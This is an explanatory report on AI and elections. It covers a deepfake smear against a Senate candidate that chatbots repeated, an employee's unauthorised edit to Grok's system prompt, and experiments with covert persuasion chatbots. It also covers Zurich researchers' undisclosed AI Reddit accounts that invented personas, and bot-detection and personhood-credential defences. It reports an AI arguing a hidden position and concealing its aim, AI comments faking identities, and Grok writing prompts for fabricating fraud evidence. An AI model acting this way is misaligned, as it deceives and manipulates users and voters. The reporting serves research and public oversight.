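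### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted a video falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual assault. The man in the video claimed that Talarico had assaulted him in 2012, while teaching him at a middle school in San Antonio.

Talarico had taught at that school, and a real Zyon Lewis had been in his class. In *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), Lewis told Lead Stories' Ed Payne that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. "He was a great teacher," he said. Lewis suspected that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook account. A detection tool rated the post's two clips 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated, and the lips didn't fully match the sound.

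Researchers at the network analysis company Graphika and elsewhere connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz in the previous election cycle. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that such videos targeted two Democratic Senate candidates.

The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, but that figure may be inflated. Four days before the video appeared, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to raise the view counts of fake posts about Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

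The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim when asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Jessica Brandt describes these findings by NewsGuard in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. The chatbots could have answered accurately that an unverified account had posted an accusation and that no established news outlet had confirmed it.

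The chatbots almost certainly found the claim through live search, since a day is too short to retrain a model on it, although Brandt writes that the models "absorbed" the content. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without having aimed at them. Until Lead Stories and NewsGuard published their fact checks on 21 October, there was a data void around an accusation that people had an obvious reason to look up.

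Brandt argues that the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". A chatbot's answer leaves out the account behind the post, which readers could inspect, and the replies that often dispute it. If the person asking has already seen the post and is trying to check it, the chatbot looks like a second, independent source when it is only repeating the post.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. According to EU DisinfoLab, a 2026 report based on 24 randomised trials with over 33,000 participants found that people often consider false AI-generated text more credible than true information. That finding covers AI-generated text in general and does not compare chatbot answers with posts. The number of voters who asked about Talarico that morning is also unknown, and it may have been far smaller than the number who saw the video.

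Showing the video to a chatbot might not have helped. In tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots were "uniformly bad" at recognising AI-generated images, including their own. Lawrence Norden, who worked on the tests, describes them in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Hendrix (2026).

### Instructions from the company

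A company usually steers its chatbot with a system prompt, instructions that the software adds to the start of every conversation and users normally don't see. Changing it takes a few minutes and affects every user at once.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that someone is organising the extermination of white South Africans. xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said this broke its rules, promised closer monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

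People noticed within hours because the replies were so out of place. An instruction that took effect only when a user raised the subject would have been much harder to spot. Velez and colleagues gave their covert chatbot this kind of instruction.

Publishing system prompts helps outsiders a little. When Norden's team asked chatbots for a hundred prompts for generating fake evidence of election fraud, most refused. Grok wrote them, remarking that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden could compare that remark with Grok's published system prompt, whose list of banned activities didn't include election disinformation. In later runs, Grok wrote the prompts without the remark. A published system prompt also doesn't show how the company trained the model.

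### Election questions before the 2026 midterms

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily, according to a June 2026 Pew survey. The survey is cited in *AI and Elections* (2026) by States United, a group that works on election rules and administration, which adds that about four in ten adults search for information with chatbots. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives a similar figure, 42%, but as a share of chatbot users, which would be only about a fifth of adults. Both figures cover searches of every kind, and fewer people will have asked about elections. But 60% of adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, so many voters get AI answers without opening a chatbot.

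Some people ask chatbots for advice as well as facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised a voter in a Los Angeles primary to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

Chatbots have become more accurate on practical election questions. In 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the answers inaccurate. When States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI about matters such as registration, polling places and candidates in autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, it found no errors in 402 responses.

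That zero somewhat overstates Google's accuracy. Around 2 February, partway through the second round, Google began replacing its election summaries with lists of links, so at least 79 of the 402 responses contained no prose that could be wrong. Answers without errors were also often incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time, mostly because Arizona had so many candidates. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers.

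The Brennan Center's tests, published in August 2026, found many more errors. A third of the responses contained a factual mistake, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. The testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and pressed the chatbots repeatedly, which is a harder test than asking for a registration deadline. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

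Yet every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even under pressure. This surprised Norden, who had expected them to give in to the user. Most election conspiracy theories recycle old themes, such as rigged machines and fake mail ballots, so a model can draw on plenty of existing rebuttals. But it can't dismiss an accusation against a particular candidate because a similar one was false, as such accusations are sometimes true.

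### Conversations that correct false beliefs

If chatbots reliably dispute election conspiracy theories, they might also talk people out of them. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested this before the 2024 presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election.

Participants described the theory they believed in their own words. An AI then fact-checked it in a conversation, with arguments tailored either to the information behind the belief or to the person's values. Both versions reduced people's confidence in their theory, compared with a control conversation and with a simple statement that the theory was wrong. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect, which fits Hackenburg's finding that facts account for most of the persuasion.

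The strongest deniers changed their views the most. This is encouraging because they might have been expected to resist, although people near the top of a scale also have the most room to move down. People who were recruited and agreed to a conversation are still easier to persuade than people who never ask a chatbot. Norden is somewhat hopeful about those who do ask, because chatbots tend to praise a suspicious user's patriotism while contradicting the theory, and he thinks people accept correction better that way.

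The ability that lets AI correct people also worries researchers in other settings. David Rand worked on both this study and the experiments in which Lin and colleagues had AI systems argue for presidential candidates. The settings differ in the task the AI is given and the information available to it. The claims about 2020 were years old, and fact-checkers had examined them many times. On the morning of 21 October 2026, a chatbot searching for news about Talarico had much less information to draw on.

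## How far persuasion measured in experiments carries over to ordinary life

Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiments described so far had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, an AI has to reach people and then get them talking about that subject. Velez and colleagues built their covert chatbot to test how persuasive an AI remains under these conditions. Eight weeks with it changed people's views of universal basic income about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

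### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot the team had built on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Much like a commercial chatbot, it could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. For the first four weeks it had no instructions about basic income. The researchers paid participants to use it for small tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to it. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

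The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot now had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of basic income. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 kept it too, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

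The hidden instruction told the chatbot to add only one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation, and to wait until the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or something similar. But the topic gave it a good chance of success, because American politicians rarely discuss basic income, so few voters have firm opinions about it. Everyday questions about work or money also offer natural openings to mention it.

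| | Covert chatbot, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group who met the topic | 60% | 100%, by design |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on a ballot-style question, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

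The lower end of the interval for the covert effect is slightly below zero before rounding. Velez and colleagues call the effect statistically significant because they had committed in advance to a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the direction the chatbot argued. Seven weekly surveys during the study showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

### Missed exposure and a weak dose

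The researchers had expected almost everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to every group's version of the chatbot, and the share rose to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks. Even with this help, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

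If the chatbot had no effect on people who never met the topic, its average effect on the others was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations

This is less than a sixth of the 0.36 for the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068, with a range from 0.000 to 0.136, under a stricter definition of exposure that counts only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. On either calculation, missed exposure explains at most a factor of two in the tenfold gap.

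Much of the rest probably comes from how little the chatbot said. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, 54 words would have about a quarter of the effect of 212, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error for the people the chatbot reached. The chatbot also argued weakly against basic income, often conceding the policy's benefits first. In the covert group, supporters of basic income moved by only 0.022 standard deviations, while opponents moved by 0.057. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents (0.42 against 0.22), so supporters weren't harder to persuade in general.

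The timing of the surveys also widened the gap between the open and covert effects. People answered questions about basic income immediately after the open conversation, while many in the covert group had last heard about it weeks earlier. In the 2025 experiments on chatbot persuasion, participants kept only 36% to 42% of their shift after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would have fallen to about 0.14. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. We therefore don't know how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after correcting for missed exposure. These people were not a random subset, but their results suggest that a covert mention has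 an effect that fades.

More mentions didn't seem to persuade people more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. Even the first group averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the result doesn't show what effect daily mentions would have.

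A company that wanted a bigger effect could make its chatbot argue at greater length or raise the subject more often, but users would be more likely to notice. Even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were each between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, larger than the change in people's views. Participants didn't use the chatbot any less during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

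### Reach, engagement and effect per conversation

The same reasoning applies to any attempt at mass persuasion:

average shift across the target audience = share reached × share of those who engage × average shift per conversation

Because the three factors multiply, a very persuasive AI achieves little if hardly anyone talks to it. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part and thinks getting people's attention is much harder. Discussing their own results, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each viewer.

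Political texting allows a rough estimate of the second factor. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that draw on campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one, although he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people didn't want.

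One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, according to Tadepalli. Suppose that a campaign texts a million voters and 17,000 reply. Suppose also that each conversation shifts opinion as much as the AI did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by 12.9 points at once and 1.9 points months later. Across all million voters, the average shift is

0.017 × 12.9 = 0.22 points at once

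0.017 × 1.9 = 0.03 points months later

Other reply rates are similar. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, says 5% to 10% of people respond. But he also says the company sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Some of the difference could be due to people who received several texts. A group supporting the liberal candidate in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

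| Who talks to the AI | Share who engage | Average shift at once (points) | Months later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid participants in an experiment | 100% | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Voters, at the top of Vector Political's range | 10% | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| Voters targeted by one midterm campaign | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Undecided voters in Wisconsin | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.02 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the reply rates come from American voters and the effects from British survey participants who were paid to discuss policies. People who reply to a campaign may already support it, or may just want to complain. In the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, only 10% to 20% of the voters who replied kept talking for an hour or more. Changing someone's vote is also harder than changing their view of a policy. Trump supporters in the 2025 election study moved by almost four points, which at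 a 1.7% reply rate would be an average shift of 0.07 points.

Texting also limits the AI to short messages. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, told NPR that his company's bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. In the lab, limiting the AI to short, slow messages made it 4.2 points less persuasive. But a campaign can text people in the last week before a vote, so the figure for months later probably understates the effect at the time of the vote.

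Even with a low reply rate, a chatbot can hold a lot of conversations. The Wisconsin chatbot had roughly as many in one election as the professional canvassers who competed against the AI had typically held in their careers, about 10,000. AI text costs almost nothing, but a campaign still has to find voters and get them to reply, which limits the savings. Simon cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

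### The missing evidence from the midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhuman at persuading people in ordinary life, the midterms should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly, and campaigns admitted that the ads had not been very effective. If AI had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should also have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

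The advertising figures are weak evidence about the kind of persuasion that the experiments measured, because a video made with AI still can't answer a viewer's objections. It may even backfire if viewers know how it was made. In a study described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, voters were significantly more distrustful of videos that carried an AI disclaimer, including some that were real.

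The polls are a crude test too. The four-point error combines everything that pollsters got wrong, including their guesses about who would vote. Republicans might have done even worse without AI. If AI changed minds in September, the October polls would already have included the change, so it would not appear in the error. And if both parties use AI, their efforts may partly cancel out.

Above all, the expected effect is far too small to detect. The texting example implies a shift of about 0.2 points, a twentieth of the polling error. Even in a randomised experiment, researchers would need to know how 980,000 people voted in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point change in a closely divided vote (2 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ 0.002²). The midterms are good evidence that AI didn't move the whole electorate by ten points, as it moved participants in some experiments, but they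 can't show whether it had a small effect or none.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations, whose AI-written posts mostly reached nobody, and to his own experience of bots. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts they convinced anyone. He may well be right about those accounts, but he can only judge bots he recognises, and the ones that persuade people are probably harder to recognise.

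His explanation for the gap is similar to Simon's. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention, read long messages and start out trusting the AI, while a real canvasser has to get people to listen in the first place. If he is right, AI should do well wherever people want to hear arguments, and an experiment on Reddit used AI in such a place.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how the system worked:

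1. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three versions of the AI.
2. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version was a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
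3. The AI wrote 16 drafts, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes. A researcher also checked every comment for harmful content.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, so personal details added almost nothing, much as in the laboratory. The third version earned one 9% of the time, and replies by people 2.7%. The personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's experts, users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. According to the abstract, no user raised a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

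These rates probably exaggerate the AI's advantage. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. People who had changed their minds may have been less likely to delete their posts. If every missing post counts as a failure and the three versions were equally common, the average success rate falls from about 15% to under 7%, still more than twice the human rate. A raw count reported by The Decoder, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, gives a similar 7.7%. The comparison with human replies was also uneven, since many people presumably wrote theirs quickly, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts.

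Part of the AI's success may have come from lying about who it was. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43% of them the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic past, and in 65% it appealed to first-hand experience. An AI model classified the comments, and the researchers checked samples of its work. They didn't test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas.

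The Zurich team had apparently planned for this. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a prompt prepared for the study that ruled out deception about facts and real events but under which the AI was "allowed to make up a persona". By the definition used here, a reply that wins trust with an invented biography is manipulation, even if every argument in it is sound.

The forum's users had asked strangers to change their minds, so engagement was close to 100% among the people whose views the experiment measured. The result is therefore compatible with Tadepalli's explanation. But it contradicts his broader claim that AI persuasion doesn't work outside studies, because the users weren't paid and didn't know they were in an experiment. The abstract has no data on the many other people who read the AI's comments without asking for them, or on whether a delta meant a lasting change of mind.

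### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told their users on 26 April. Many users objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent, profiled them and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed bots. Some also asked how the researchers knew they had been arguing with people rather than other bots, which is also a fair question about the results. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

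The university at first defended the study's value. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A spokesperson later said that the ethics committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force, and that the committee would in future review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand (the full statement is in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). SWI swissinfo.ch reported concerns that profiling the users had broken data protection law.

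The interviewee in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compares the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before approaching pupils. He or she also says that an AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category.

Asking for consent can affect the results, however. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on their guard. The Zurich researchers avoided that problem by deceiving people. After the reaction to their study, few universities are likely to approve a repeat, so the result may remain unreplicated for a long time.

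### A hidden instruction that did change minds

Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment to test a covert chatbot in a proper conversation. In July 2026, before the basic income study began, they randomly gave the chatbot one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health, then paid participants to discuss social media with it. One instruction was to argue that social media is good for people, steer web searches towards supporting evidence and never reveal its aim. The other was to present both sides.

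The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about five times the covert effect in the main study. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, which could be chance. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful stayed about 0.1 standard deviations lower for most of that time. The researchers hadn't preregistered this test, but it suggests that the basic income chatbot's small effect wasn't due to secrecy.

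In ordinary life, people aren't paid to ask a chatbot about social media, but they may ask because a teacher has set an essay on it or because they are worried parents. Anyone who asks a biased chatbot for such a reason has the kind of long, focused conversation with it that participants in the basic income study rarely had.

### Small effects on many people

A tiny average effect can still matter if it applies to enough people. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that even modest effects become important when text is cheap and easy to spread. Velez and colleagues also accept that effects as small as those they measured "could matter in a close election". A shift of one percentage point would pass a proposal that would otherwise lose with 49.6% of the vote.

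For a chatbot with a billion users, a shift of one point would be ten million people. But the interval around that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which would mean anything from 16 million people moving away from the intended position to 37 million moving toward it. The calculation also assumes that all users use the chatbot as often as the paid participants did. If only a quarter of voters did, the shift across the electorate would be a quarter of a point.

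The scale of persuasion also depends on who is persuading. A campaign can choose its subject but struggles to get people to reply. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, but they rarely talk to the chatbot about politics. On the researchers' platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and roughly one in 10,000 was a request for advice on how to vote.

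The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a determined company could also train the model to be more persuasive or make it favour biased sources. It could tilt answers on many subjects at once, which would give it more chances to influence users but also give outside testers more chances to detect the bias. Its best opportunities would come from users who raise politics themselves, but these are likely to be the most politically engaged users, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

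## Detecting bots, proving who is human, and requiring disclosure

Most proposed defences against AI manipulation target fake accounts. Platforms can search for accounts that act together, ask users to prove that they are people, or label what AI has made. These measures could make it harder to fake a majority. They do little about a company that biases its own chatbot, because its users already know they are talking to a machine.

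### Looking for coordination

A single post contains little evidence of whether AI wrote it. People who try to tell AI text from human text are right only 50% to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, according to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), and software is unreliable on short texts. Investigators therefore compare accounts with each other. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this method assumes real users differ in what they do online, so accounts that behave too much alike are probably linked.

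Suppose that 10,000 links circulate in a week and two accounts each share 20 of them. If the accounts chose independently and all links were equally popular, they would have 20 × 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.04, links in common on average. Ten in common would be very suspicious. Software makes this comparison for every pair of accounts, connects the pairs that overlap too much, and looks for tightly connected groups. It can do the same with hashtags, wording or posting times. It has to give less weight to links that are popular with everyone.

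Schroeder and colleagues recommend this approach because it judges accounts by their behaviour, so nobody has to decide which posts are true. But people who organise a protest also share the same links at the same time, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses that not all coordination is manipulation.

AI-written text removes much of the overlap between posts that detectors look for. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested this on 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. The researchers added campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which messages were fake. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, left out links or staggered its posts. Timing was a doubtful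 clue anyway, because a tenth of forwards between these channels came within about two minutes of the original post.

A detector that compared meanings did better. Such software turns each message into a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. The detector found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones, and it wrongly flagged some political perspectives more often than others.

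An operator who makes a campaign less visible to avoid detection also makes it less effective, however, because a false majority has no effect unless people notice it. Detection can therefore limit a campaign's visibility even when it can't find every account. This probably helps least in small forums, where a few dozen accounts can already look like a large group.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated social networks, because defenders can't see how a real swarm makes its decisions. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors in a simulation, and all of them failed. The simulated channels' ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the planted campaigns didn't stand out. Until simulations become more varied, a detector's score in one may be a poor guide to how it would do on a real platform.

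### When half the flagged accounts belong to people

Even an accurate detector makes many false accusations if bots are rare. Suppose that a platform has 100 million accounts and 1% of them are bots. Its detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people:

bots flagged = 1,000,000 × 0.95 = 950,000

people flagged = 99,000,000 × 0.01 = 990,000

If 1% of accounts are bots, and a detector catches about 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of human accounts, about 51% of the accounts it flags belong to people. This share is high because human accounts outnumber bots 99 to 1, so even a 1% error rate flags many people. If 10% of accounts were bots, only 9% of those flagged by the same detector would belong to people.

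Real detectors have had much higher error rates. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) reports that a leading Twitter detector wrongly flagged 15% of human accounts and missed 11% of bots. The table applies different error rates to the same 100 million accounts.

| Detector | Bots flagged | People flagged | People as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of bots, flags 1% of people | 950,000 | 990,000 | 51% |
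| Catches 89% of bots, flags 15% of people (the 2017 rates) | 890,000 | 14,850,000 | 94% |
| Catches 95% of bots, flags 0.05% of people | 950,000 | 49,500 | 5% |

A platform could match or beat the results in the bottom row by requiring two detectors to agree, provided their mistakes were independent. Two such detectors, each with the error rates in the top row, would together flag 902,500 bots and only 9,900 people. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because the 2017 detector tended to misjudge unusually active people who retweeted a lot, and a second detector might well misjudge them too.

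*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) examined Botometer, the tool that most academic studies of bots had used. In April 2018 Botometer classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the members' accounts had become part of its training data. It still classified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and 61% of the bots in one collection as human.

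Counting flagged accounts is also a bad way to measure how common bots are. In the first example, the detector flags 1.94% of all accounts, nearly twice the true share of bots. In principle, researchers can correct for this:

share of bots = (share flagged − share of people wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of bots caught − share of people wrongly flagged)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0194 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01), or 1%. But the correction requires the error rates for the group under study, and the results for Congress show how much those rates can change. One study found that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties in 2017 were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%.

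They then inspected hundreds of flagged accounts by hand and found no automated accounts posing as people to manipulate opinion. An estimate that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots came from a version of Botometer, without a manual check. This appears to be the top of the range given earlier in connection with the spiral of silence. Checking by hand was reasonable for the bots of 2019, but it would be much less reliable now that people can't recognise AI text.

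### Warnings, defensive bots and an observatory

Since so many flagged accounts may belong to people, a platform has good reason not to delete them automatically. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that label posts from likely swarms and let users hide or demote them. In an earlier version of their article, they describe the shields as small programs in the browser or operating system that would do the scoring on the user's own device to protect privacy.

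Warning people about an account does less damage than deleting it. But with the detector from the first example, about half of the accounts labelled as ones that might be bots would belong to people, and their neighbours would see that label in an official-looking notice. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that if shields collect feedback from users, a swarm could approve its own propaganda and report its opponents.

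The article in *Science* also considers defensive AI agents, clearly labelled with who runs them, that would post accurate information and warn communities under attack. The researchers call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because state tools for intervening in speech are "inherently political and risky". A government could use them to suppress dissent or promote itself. The researchers would accept such agents only with independent oversight, published criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and clear labels on everything the agents post. The agents should act only where someone has verified manipulation, because a flood of well-meant bots would drown out people too.

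They also doubt that honest swarms could beat dishonest ones. Outrage and fear spread more easily than careful argument, and an honest operator can't pose as an invented person, such as a nurse with a high electricity bill.

The proposed AI Influence Observatory would be less intrusive. Universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents. The published article describes a distributed network, whereas the earlier version called for a UN-backed body. The observatory could fill a gap, because AI companies and platforms each see only part of a campaign, but it would need data that companies may not want to share. Publishing methods could also help manipulators, who can learn from public accounts of how investigators caught them, as Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Influence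 Campaigns*.

Platforms have little incentive to find bots, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want audited figures on bot traffic and no advertising revenue for content that swarms spread. They suggest app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that don't comply, but warn governments might use such powers to punish platforms selectively.

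### Proof of personhood

A platform could ask its users for proof of personhood instead of guessing which accounts are bots. This proof is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real and distinct human, ideally without revealing who. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how this could counter AI-powered deception, though researchers first proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s.

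An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential after a check that includes an offline step like an in-person appointment. When the holder joins a forum, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum sees a pseudonym that stays the same for that person there but is different everywhere else. So the forum can refuse a second account, but it can't find out who the person is or what they do on other sites, even if it compares records with the issuer.

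The scheme relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography, as Adler and colleagues judged it to be in 2024. It would make it harder to fake a majority, because an operator who used a language model to invent a thousand characters would need a thousand credentials to give them accounts. It would not stop someone with a credential from pasting in AI text, or anyone from planting pages for chatbots to find.

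Some related systems exist. Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia's Person Credential and the European Union's digital identity wallets. World ID, launched in 2023 by a company that Sam Altman co-founded, issues a credential after scanning a person's irises. Estonia's national identity card also uses cryptography, but it isn't meant to hide the user's identity.

The scheme could exclude people. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, and that biometric checks such as iris scans create their own privacy risks. Dissidents who need anonymity would have to trust the mathematics, and perhaps also the government that issued the credential. Several issuers would give people a choice, but if five issuers each gave everyone a credential, one person could open five accounts. Bans would also become harsher, because someone wrongly banned today can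 open a new account but could not do so under a strict one-credential rule.

The biggest weakness may be that people can rent out their credentials. A credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that the same person is writing the posts. If people rented theirs out for $10 a month, an invented but not implausible price, a thousand accounts would cost an operator $10,000 a month, less than a tenth of what the Internet Research Agency paid in wages for its US desk. Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking users periodically to make account hijacking harder. This would also make rental less convenient, since the owner would have to keep taking part.

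They also propose a symbolic subscription fee to deter botnets. The fee would need careful design. Musulan and colleagues report that X gives paying accounts priority in what users see, so a botnet operator who pays there gets a larger audience.

Proof of personhood would have made little difference to some of the most successful known campaigns. The unwitting employees of "Dark Clark", for example, could each have obtained a credential honestly.

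### How much AI content gets a label

Provenance is a record of where content came from. AI companies can attach machine-readable marks to the images and videos their tools produce, and platforms can read these marks and show users a label. This works only if nobody removes the mark and the platform looks for it.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. In Indicator's second test, in 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105.

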